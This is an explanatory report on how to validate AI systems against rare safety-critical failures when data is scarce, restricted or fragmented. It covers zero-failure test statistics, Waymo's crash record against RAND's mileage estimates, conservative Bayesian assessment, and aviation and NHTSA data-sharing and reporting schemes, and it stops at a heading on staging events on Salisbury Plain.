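# Validating AI for rare safety-critical failures when data is scarce, restricted or split between organisations

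## Why rare failures leave so little to learn from

Validation means gathering evidence that a system performs acceptably in its intended use. For most AI systems, that evidence comes from running the system many times and counting its errors. This doesn't work for catastrophic but very rare failures, because ordinary operation and testing produce few or no examples of them. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), by the defence company Thales and the AI firm Faculty, describes a typical case. A team trying to build a detector to pick out a particular kind of object from seabed clutter in acoustic images had 28 real images of the object and 1,248 of clutter.

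Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is misleading when so few images contain objects. A program that labelled every image "clutter" would be right for 1,248 of the 1,276 images, or 97.8 percent, and would find none of the objects. Thales therefore gave more weight to recall, the share of real positive cases that a detector finds. A false alarm takes up some of an operator's time, but one missed target could be a disaster.

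A more general form of this difficulty is a central theme of the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the bodies that advise the US government on science and engineering. Machine learning (ML) fits a program to examples instead of having engineers write out its rules, usually by minimising the average error over those examples. Rare cases carry little weight in that average, so a model can lower its overall error by getting better at common cases and worse at rare ones. The study finds that ML components fall short of safety standards partly because they rely on "statistical assumptions that discount rare events".

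The National Academies committee compares the best accuracy it cites on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the error rate it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The accuracy is 97.0 percent, which means an error rate of 3 percent, while the baseline is 10⁻⁹, or one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because an error rate per photograph differs from a failure rate for a whole system, which may also have radar or laser sensors that catch some of the camera's mistakes. Still, the two error rates differ by a factor of about thirty million, and a change of units is unlikely to close that gap. The committee concludes that engineers will have to design systems that reach the required rate even though their ML components cannot. It studied machines that act in the physical world, with knowledge as of the end of 2024, and did not focus on chatbots.

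### Scarcity, restriction and fragmentation

A team that says it lacks data on a rare failure may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

Scarcity means that the event seldom happens. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million sectors (flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person would fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Even if every airline and manufacturer shared its accident files, researchers would have very few accidents to study.

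Data is restricted when records exist but the people who need them may not use or share them. Bouwman, Ecclestone and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic side-scan sonar data for detecting mine-like contacts*, trained a detector on artificial sonar images because information about mines is secret. More surveying would not have solved their problem, because outside developers still could not have seen a navy's records.

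Fragmentation means that each holder has a few cases and records them in its own way. This problem remains even when restrictions on sharing are lifted. For example, five hospitals might each have four cases in which an AI system missed a rare tumour, and all agree to share them. One hospital might log a miss only if the patient came to harm, another might include misses that a radiologist caught in time, and a third might keep the scan but not the software version. The pooled data would contain twenty records, but nobody could say how many describe the same kind of failure, or whether a patient who changed hospitals appears twice.

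Real reporting schemes differ in much the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares them by the type of incident they accept, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. Each of these choices affects which events get recorded, so compulsory reports of actual harm from one scheme cannot simply be combined with voluntary reports of near misses from another.

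Many projects face several obstacles at once. The difficulties that Thales lists for defence include the sensitivity of the data and unsettled questions of who owns and stores it. Thales also lists the possibility that the platform making a recording cannot keep it and return it to the manufacturer, which does not fit neatly into any of the three obstacles. In that case the event happened and no secrecy rule prevents sharing the data, but the people building the detector receive no usable record. To them this looks like scarcity, although a better recorder might help more than any amount of synthetic data.

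A team can make as many artificial examples as it likes without asking anyone's permission, but it may still need real ones for testing. Bouwman and colleagues tested the mine detector on a recently published set of real naval mines, so even this synthetic approach depended on somebody having released real records. According to the National Academies, few public data sets exist for safety-critical applications, and those cover only a handful of uses.

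### The problem in six fields

The mix of obstacles varies by field. In defence, the targets are rare, and secrecy and poor recording at sea or in the field make data scarcer still. In nuclear power, a team validating an AI component for emergency shutdown has hardly any real meltdowns to test it against, and the National Academies use a reactor meltdown as their example of a rare but potentially catastrophic harm. Aviation has few accidents, but it can also draw on near misses. *Safe for Whom?*, an opinion piece by a pilot on CircleID, describes how American pilots can report these to NASA with their identity protected and with limited immunity. Road crashes are more common, but particular circumstances are still rare. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in so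 few training images that the model may never learn it. In medicine, developers may train an imaging system at a university hospital and then install it where most patients are military veterans or live in rural areas, so that conditions once rare in the data become common. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, take requests on almost any topic, which makes it hard even to list the situations in which a dangerous failure could occur.

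### Two jobs for the same few examples

Teams want rare examples both to teach an AI system to recognise or handle the rare event and to measure how often the system itself fails. These two uses have different data requirements.

Training examples need not match real-world frequencies. Student pilots, for example, practise engine failures far more often than engines fail. In some of its experiments, Thales expanded the real positives in the training set to 1,251 by rotating, flipping and adding noise to the originals. It also gave real images extra weight during training in several of the mixtures. Both are reasonable ways to help a model learn unusual cases.

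Altered copies of the same case add almost nothing to a measurement. If a detector misses an object because of its shape, it will probably miss a rotated version too, and counting the two as separate failures would overstate how much the team had tested. A measurement needs cases that are independent of one another and of the training data.

The rare event and the system's failure also have different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship meets a mine once in 10,000 hours at sea and that its detector misses one mine in twenty. The ship will then pass an undetected mine about once in 200,000 hours. Improving the detector changes only the miss rate. A set of labelled images can help to estimate that rate, but the rate of meeting mines has to come from records of where ships sailed and what they found there.

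Why not use the same examples for both jobs? A large model can fit its training examples closely, including their accidents of lighting or background, so a good score on them shows little about the next case. Developers therefore divide their data. The model learns from a training set. They compare versions and settings on a validation set, and they keep a test set aside for the final measurement. ("Validation" has a narrower meaning in this phrase than in the validation of a whole system, and the two are easy to confuse.)

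The Thales team first set some images aside for testing and divided the rest between training and validation. Training runs through the examples many times and produces a series of slightly different models, and the team kept the one with the best validation score. It then used the validation images to set a threshold, the probability above which the detector labels an image positive. It computed the scores on the test set only after that. By this point the validation score overstates the detector's performance, because the team chose both the model and the threshold to do well on those same images, and if a team tries enough versions, one will do well by luck.

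It is hard to divide 28 positives between training, validation and testing. In the experiments that used the real positives without altered copies, 11 went into training, which left 17 for validation and testing together. Even if all 17 had gone into the test set, each missed object would have changed recall by about six percentage points. Such a test could not reliably distinguish a detector that misses one object in twenty from one that misses one in a hundred. Moving more images into the test set would make the measurement more precise but leave fewer for training.

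Established safety practice is to separate training and testing more than this. Hodge and colleagues say that only the training set should be available while the model learns, and that independent testers should verify the model before deployment. The National Academies say that a separate team should check the system, with its own data requirements and its own data collection. This advice is sound but hard to follow with 28 examples, because the second team would have to find its own targets on the seabed. Teams are therefore under the most pressure to reuse examples when they have few of them, which is also when reuse does the most harm.

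### Frequencies, exposure and artificial examples

A test score is an average over the test set, but performance in service depends on the operating distribution, which is the range of situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system and claim it is safe. A car's domain might include driving in fog, and its operating distribution would also include how often it meets fog.

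A system's error rate can change with the frequency of rare cases, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose a detector errs on 1 percent of common cases and 40 percent of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1 percent of its use, its overall error rate is about 1.4 percent. If they make up 10 percent, the rate is 4.9 percent. This can happen to the imaging system that moves from a university hospital to a veterans' hospital. It can also happen to a camera system trained on daytime images and used at night, although there the images themselves have changed too. For the same reason, a test set deliberately filled with rare cases is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate unless someone corrects the result using the real frequencies.

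Exposure is the amount of operation, in hours, miles or encounters, in which an event could have occurred. A record of no accidents means little unless we know the exposure behind it. The aviation figure is informative because it includes the number of flights as well as deaths. The unit must be chosen carefully, because a million miles on dry motorways give a car no exposure to black ice, and months at sea give a mine detector no exposure to mines if the ship never passes one. The exposure needed to demonstrate failure rates as low as the safety standards require soon exceeds what any test programme could supply.

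Hodge and colleagues point out that some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record on purpose. No one will stage real collisions with pedestrians to collect data, for example. This is much of the appeal of synthetic data, which comes from a simulator or a generative model instead of a sensor. Synthetic examples used for training have to be close enough to reality to improve the model. Using them to measure failure rates is more demanding, because a failure rate on synthetic cases is useful only if we know how it relates to the rate on real ones. The two rates can be very different. In the acoustic project, a model trained only on synthetic images scored almost perfectly on synthetic test images and far worse on real ones.

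### Putting the evidence together

A single test is therefore unlikely to settle whether a system is safe against a rare failure. Safety engineers instead assemble an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used approach to deciding whether a system is safe enough. Engineers start from safety requirements for the whole system, work out what each ML component must do to meet them, and link each requirement to evidence. Someone has to approve the case before deployment, and the developers have to keep it up to date while the system is in use.

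In an invented example, the main claim about a survey ship might be that it will not pass within fifty metres of a mine. The supporting argument could be that the detector finds most mines, a second sensor finds many of those the detector misses, and the ship slows down when either reading is doubtful. Limited evidence about the detector then matters less than it would if the ship relied on the detector alone. But this is true only to the extent that the two sensors fail for different reasons, and both might miss a mine half buried in silt.

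Some assumptions in such an argument cannot be tested in advance. For example, developers can check whether a system notices unfamiliar objects by showing it objects they kept out of its training, but the result applies in service only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones it will meet there. The National Academies say nobody can verify this before deployment. An assurance case can at least state the assumption, so that a reviewer can dispute it and an operator knows what to watch for. The National Academies also want regulation that would require developers to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, similar to existing arrangements in civil aviation.

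## State the claim and work out how much data it needs

A testable claim specifies the failure, the unit of exposure, the conditions of use, the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence required. The claim that a detector "is safe" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify what result would count against it. For the detector built from 28 images of seabed targets, a testable claim might read, with invented details: "Version 2.1 finds at least 90 percent of targets within 50 metres of the sonar, over sand or gravel, at 95 percent confidence." The team should settle this wording before it sees the results, because if it can redefine failure afterwards, it will usually find a definition under which the system passes.

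### Deciding what to count

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash record with that of human drivers, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Waymo must report any physical contact that allegedly caused damage or injury. The human figures come from police reports, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Simply counting crashes in both sources would make the driverless cars look worse than they are. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and it raises the human figure for injuries to account for unreported crashes.

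Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as either of them, but would look twice as dangerous compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo puts the 2022 rates for the United States at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so choosing the wrong one would distort the comparison by a factor of about 1.7.

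For a component inside the car, the natural unit is often a decision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count each decision as one trial, however many camera frames went into it. They count only decisions made under a narrow set of conditions, such as one software version at junctions with traffic lights, in daylight, on dry city streets, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Judging whether a decision was right can be hard. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented a crash or braked for no reason. Finding out which means reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, and that requires assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

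A claim also has to make clear whether fault matters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These all count in a claim about crashes involving the car, but most would be left out of a claim about crashes caused by its software. Counting every crash is easier, because people can argue about fault for years, but the total then includes crashes caused by other people's mistakes as well as the software's.

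### How much a test without failures can show

The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and that p stays the same throughout. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

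(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, 300 trials would pass without a failure no more than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean the system has a 95 percent probability of being good enough. That probability also depends on what the team knew before the test.

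Suppose the seabed detector found all 28 real targets in a fair test, with none of them used for training. Writing r for recall, r²⁸ = 0.05 gives r = 0.899, so a perfect score supports a recall of at least about 90 percent. If the detector missed one target, its score would be 27 out of 28, or 96 percent. To find what that supports, we look for the recall at which 27 or more successes would have only a 5 percent chance:

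r²⁸ + 28r²⁷(1 − r) = 0.05

The solution is about 84 percent, so a single miss costs six percentage points.

| Recall to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Real targets the detector must find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999999% | about 3 billion |

The last row corresponds to one failure in a billion, which the National Academies give as the baseline for safety-critical systems. At one trial a second, the three billion trials it requires would take about 95 years. Simulation can shorten this, provided the team can show that the simulator resembles reality. All the figures are minimums, because they rise if the system fails during the test. With one miss in the test for 99 percent recall, for example, the team needs 473 targets instead of 299.

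This counting is still necessary after testers find a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late for certain combinations of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground. Testers who find such a combination still need to know how often aircraft fly in those conditions.

Ray and Thakkar also show how to avoid some of the sampling. In one of their examples, a fault can occur only when an input is 50 or more, and only 0.57 percent of inputs are that large. Their tool proves that the program behaves correctly on inputs below 50, then samples only from the rest, where each trial is about 176 times as informative as one drawn from the full range. On programs of this kind they needed up to a hundred times fewer runs. But the tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs whose frequencies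 are known. Nobody has a list of the images a camera might see and how often each would occur, so the method suits the conventional software around a neural network better than the network itself.

### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. When the report was published, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

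Cars that do sometimes kill people would need far more test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. An 80 percent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers would require more than 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more frequent, so the same comparison for reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

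Waymo has since driven roughly the distance in the first calculation. It reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and a pace of over 4 million a week (Waymo, 2026), and its safety data page lists 271.3 million through June. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that RAND's figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles assumed only 100 cars, and that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on each of 250 days a year would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could justify mass operation before it began. Aviation regulators know that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they still have to judge whether it will have few too. Waymo's mileage is good evidence about the service it has already run, but that evidence wasn't available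 when the service began.

Waymo now has enough data to settle how it compares with human drivers on many types of crash in the places where it operates. The table shows Waymo's crash counts through June 2026 beside the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The serious injury figures are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Statistically clear? |
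|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | Yes |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death, all types | about 58 | about 3 | Yes |
| Airbag, head-on | 13 | 9 | No |

The head-on row shows how much less certain a result is when counts are small. If Waymo's cars were exactly as likely as human drivers to have a head-on crash, they would still have nine or fewer about one time in six.

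Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it bases them on crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data for others to check. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports them. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only the kinds of crashes that people would normally report to the police. The same check is hard to make for Waymo's competitors because, according to IIHS, they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to.

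It is still unclear how Waymo's driverless cars compare with human drivers on deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and at least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. One, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, happened in San Francisco in January 2025. According to *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's web page, a Tesla travelling at about 98 miles an hour struck several vehicles at a red light, including an empty, stationary Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes the other crash, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and a second vehicle then hit him and drove off. A copy of Waymo's federal filing, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the severity as "Fatality".

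Waymo's fleet has had two deaths in 271 million miles, where we would expect three at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is almost no evidence of an improvement, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance more than 40 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, the data are consistent with a rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Waymo would have to reach about 580 million miles with no further deaths to rule out a rate above the human one. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

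In both crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Excluding them for that reason would lower the count to zero and the bound to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would then also have to exclude deaths that human drivers did not cause, which would lower the human rate too.

The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock noted that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports a rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, including 1.34 in 2022.

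Using the 2022 death rate in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces the distance that must be driven without a death from 275 million miles to about 224 million. National figures are a rough guide because they include motorways, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities.

### False alarms

The arithmetic so far covers misses, but a detector can also raise false alarms. Suppose the dangerous event occurs in one case per million, and the detector raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of ordinary cases. In a million cases it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, if it misses nothing, one true alarm. Because only about one alarm in a thousand is real, an operator who investigates every alarm may well stop looking carefully before a real one occurs.

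The result surprises people because a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent sounds excellent. Salako and Muhammad note that the common plots of recall against false-alarm rate can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. It's more useful to report precision, the share of alarms that are real, which here is about 0.1 percent. To raise only one false alarm per real event, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

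Ordinary cases are usually plentiful, so teams can often demonstrate low false-alarm rates even when they cannot demonstrate high recall. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate below one in a million takes three million ordinary cases without a false alarm. The seabed project had 1,248 images of clutter. Even if its detector had raised no false alarms on them, this would only have supported a rate below 0.24 percent, or 2,400 false alarms per million images.

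A claim needs separate limits for misses and false alarms, and the test records have to distinguish the two. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log didn't separate them, assessors would see only four failures, an error rate of 0.008 percent. But if, for illustration, only 20 of those decisions had called for an intervention, the monitor would have missed one in ten of them. Salako and Muhammad found that coarse records can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

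### Correlated trials, new software and new conditions

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials of an unchanging system in unchanging conditions, and real tests rarely satisfy all of this.

Suppose the 28 target images show only seven objects, each photographed four times, and the detector always finds either all four views of an object or none. The test then contains only seven independent trials. A perfect score would support a recall of at least 65 percent, compared with 90 percent if all 28 images were independent.

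Operational testing has the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make a series of mistakes, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. When they allowed for doubts about whether trials were independent, they found cases in which a test with no failures gave less confidence than a test with some. This can happen because a long unbroken run of successes might mean either that the system is reliable or that the trials were so alike that they amounted to very few independent ones. An isolated failure among many successes is some evidence against the second explanation.

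Strictly, miles driven on earlier software do not count towards a new version, so each version starts from zero. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because dividing them would leave too little data for each, and it relies on a separate safety case to approve new releases. The pooled record shows how the service has performed over its history, with more weight on recent years because the fleet has grown, but it cannot show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones.

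After fixing the fault behind a failure, a team can discard the old results and start counting again, but it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation and to assume that the fix made no difference to reliability. Littlewood and Wright showed this in a 1997 analysis cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

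New conditions raise a similar problem. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the cities it covers have little snow, so it provides no evidence about either. Even an ordinary new city provides little evidence at first. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in its first 5.4 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 30 percent of the time. Confidence about serious crashes in Atlanta therefore has to come mostly from the other cities' data and the assumption that Atlanta resembles them.

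### Using what the team already knows

The 3/n rule ignores what was known about the system before the test. Engineers have usually reviewed the design, tested the parts and added safeguards before a car goes on the road. Bayesian inference can take this into account. It starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior in detail.

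Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and their collaborators have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then searches every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to RAND's question. They suppose that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The most pessimistic prior assigns that 90 percent to the cars exactly meeting the goal, and the other 10 percent to their being only just worse than human drivers, because a test would take longest to expose that.

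The odds that the cars are good are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1, so road testing has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If p is the human death rate per mile and g is the company's goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − g)). Reaching 95 percent confidence therefore takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, so testing has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

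A single death sharply increases the miles needed to show that the cars match human drivers, to about 1.6 billion by the same formula. This is because the most pessimistic prior now puts the 90 percent on cars so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that these cars are not that safe. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate 3.9 billion miles after one death. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand gives 1.15 billion for the same claim.

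The assessor can also use the method to work out how much more driving is needed after a software change. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original needed. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for thinking that the original met its design goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the original. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

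Much therefore depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on two kinds of evidence. One is a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The other is how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that assurance work, such as the 71 objectives that an aviation standard sets for the most critical software, should raise the probability that a program contains no faults. They proposed experiments to check this, so using thorough engineering to justify a particular probability was still a hypothesis. Justifying one is even harder for machine learning, where, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, engineers cannot yet prove a design correct.

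At the most demanding targets, testing adds little even to a good prior. Strigini recalls that in 1993 he and Bev Littlewood examined a limit of one accident per billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli also argued that year that testing could not establish such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini found that flying an airliner before certification adds almost nothing to its makers' existing confidence. In the odds formula, for example, 10,000 hours without an accident would multiply the odds by about 1.00001. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the other evidence offered for such claims was too weak to make them plausible. Conservative Bayesian inference does not solve this problem, because no amount of accident-free driving will support a claim stricter than the goal in the assessor's prior. If that goal is for a company's cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, more driving cannot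 support a claim that they are 1,000 times safer.

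## Get access to the real cases that exist

Testing a detector and estimating how often it fails both require real cases, so a team should find out early who holds them, what form they are in, what exposure data comes with them and what restrictions apply. Here is an invented example of an inventory for the seabed detector:

| Holder | Cases | Form | Exposure data | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
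| Navy | 40 mines | Sonar images | Ships' logs | Classified |
| Survey company | 12 suspicious objects | Sonar images | None kept | Commercially secret |
| University | 9 dummy mines | Sonar images | None, because staff placed the dummies | None |
| Detector's manufacturer | 15 missed targets | Written complaints | None kept | Customer contracts |

The team could run its detector on only 61 of the 76 cases, because the manufacturer kept no images for the other 15. Only the navy's 40 cases could help show how often ships meet mines. The team should also record which cases developers have already used for training, since those can't go into the final test.

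In some industries nobody has a full list of the AI systems in use, let alone of their failures. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes the uses of AI in nuclear work as numerous, growing and poorly documented. Verma and Williams want people across the industry to declare when they use it. Without such declarations, an inventory that lists no nuclear AI failures could mean that none have happened, or that the people who investigated a fault never learned that AI was involved.

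### Why holders restrict their records

Governments classify records that would reveal tactics or weaknesses. Images of the mines that a navy's detector missed would show an enemy which mines to lay. Removing names and dates would hardly help, because the sensitive information is in the images. *Bytes and Battles* (Afina and Grand-Clément, 2024) lists the difficulty of finding or creating relevant training and test data among the main problems for military AI.

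Legal privilege, in the broad sense used here, protects certain safety reports from disclosure so that people will keep making them. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who knows about it. If she could lose her job for reporting it, she has a strong reason to say nothing.

Companies keep records secret to protect their products from competitors. When they report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, they may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed to drive in), and the written account of what happened. Without these, it is hard for an outside assessor to tell which system failed or whether the car was driving outside those conditions.

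Privacy law protects the people who appear in the records, such as patients in scans or pedestrians on video. Rare cases are especially hard to anonymise, since a town may have only one patient with a particular tumour. European data protection law allows exceptions for defence and national security, but Afina and Grand-Clément point out that each one must be necessary and proportionate. A defence ministry therefore has to justify each exception.

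The right solution depends on which of these reasons applies, so it helps to ask the holder before proposing one. A confidentiality agreement might satisfy a manufacturer, for example, but would do little for a pilot who is afraid of her own employer.

### Secure rooms, pooled data and protected reports

Staff with security clearance get the fullest access by working inside the data holder's building, where they can study the raw recordings, check the labels and question the people who were there. But clearance takes time, and officials may let only summary results leave the building, so everyone outside has to trust the cleared staff. If outsiders can't enter, the holder may agree to run the outsiders' software on its records and release only the scores.

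Aviation uses pooling more, in which a trusted body collects records from many operators and removes identifying details. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched the best-known scheme, ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing), in October 2007. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has a similar programme called Data4Safety.

*Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the American business aviation association NBAA, argues for pooling data because many operators generate too little to understand their own risks. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 200,000 flights. An operator with 5,000 flights a year would see one every 40 years, while 40 such operators sharing data would see about one a year.

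In August 2015 ASIAS had 45 airlines and 15 business operators as members, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By April 2019 it had 47 airlines and 88 business operators, along with universities, manufacturers and maintenance companies (NBAA, 2019). The people who recruited the business operators told the Flight Safety Foundation that the operators' willingness to join grew out of work on combining flight data about 15 years earlier. Anyone setting up a similar pool for AI failures will probably need to spend years earning potential members' trust.

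Pooled records are less useful to a validation team than the originals. Once the operator, date and aircraft are removed, nobody can ask the crew a follow-up question or check whether two reports describe the same flight. An AI developer would also need the software version, which could identify the operator if only one airline uses that version.

Much of the data in such pools comes from voluntary reports, which depend on legal protection. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposes this protection for a body that grew out of the ASIAS executive board. The FAA would withhold information that companies volunteer about safety problems affecting more than one operator, even if someone requested it under freedom of information law. The protection would last indefinitely but would not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.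 The FAA could still publish summaries that identify nobody.

The FAA argues that companies will be reluctant to share sensitive information if the public might see it, and that early reports may be incomplete or wrong. This is plausible, but the FAA gives no estimate of how many reports it would lose. The proposal would also protect information about which companies had carried out the recommended safety improvements, so a researcher studying whether an improvement had reduced accidents might be unable to find out who had adopted it.

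### Compulsory reporting

A regulator can also compel companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay attentive throughout.

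Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and less serious crashes that damage property go into monthly reports. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

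This version took effect in June 2025 and narrowed what companies must report. They can now leave out a crash in which another vehicle hit theirs if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and none of the more serious conditions applies. A fall in reported crashes after that date could therefore come from the new threshold rather than better driving.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected a proposal to change the order to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It also refused to collect total mileage, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, but the public reports list crashes without exposure data. They are useful for finding situations to test, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source, as is available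 for Waymo.

Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, objects that NHTSA's definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. NHTSA kept the definition broad so that companies would not have to judge subjectively which incidents qualify. The broad definition seems better for validation, because an analyst can remove irrelevant crashes from a data set but can't add those that companies chose not to report.

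### Staging the event on Salisbury Plain

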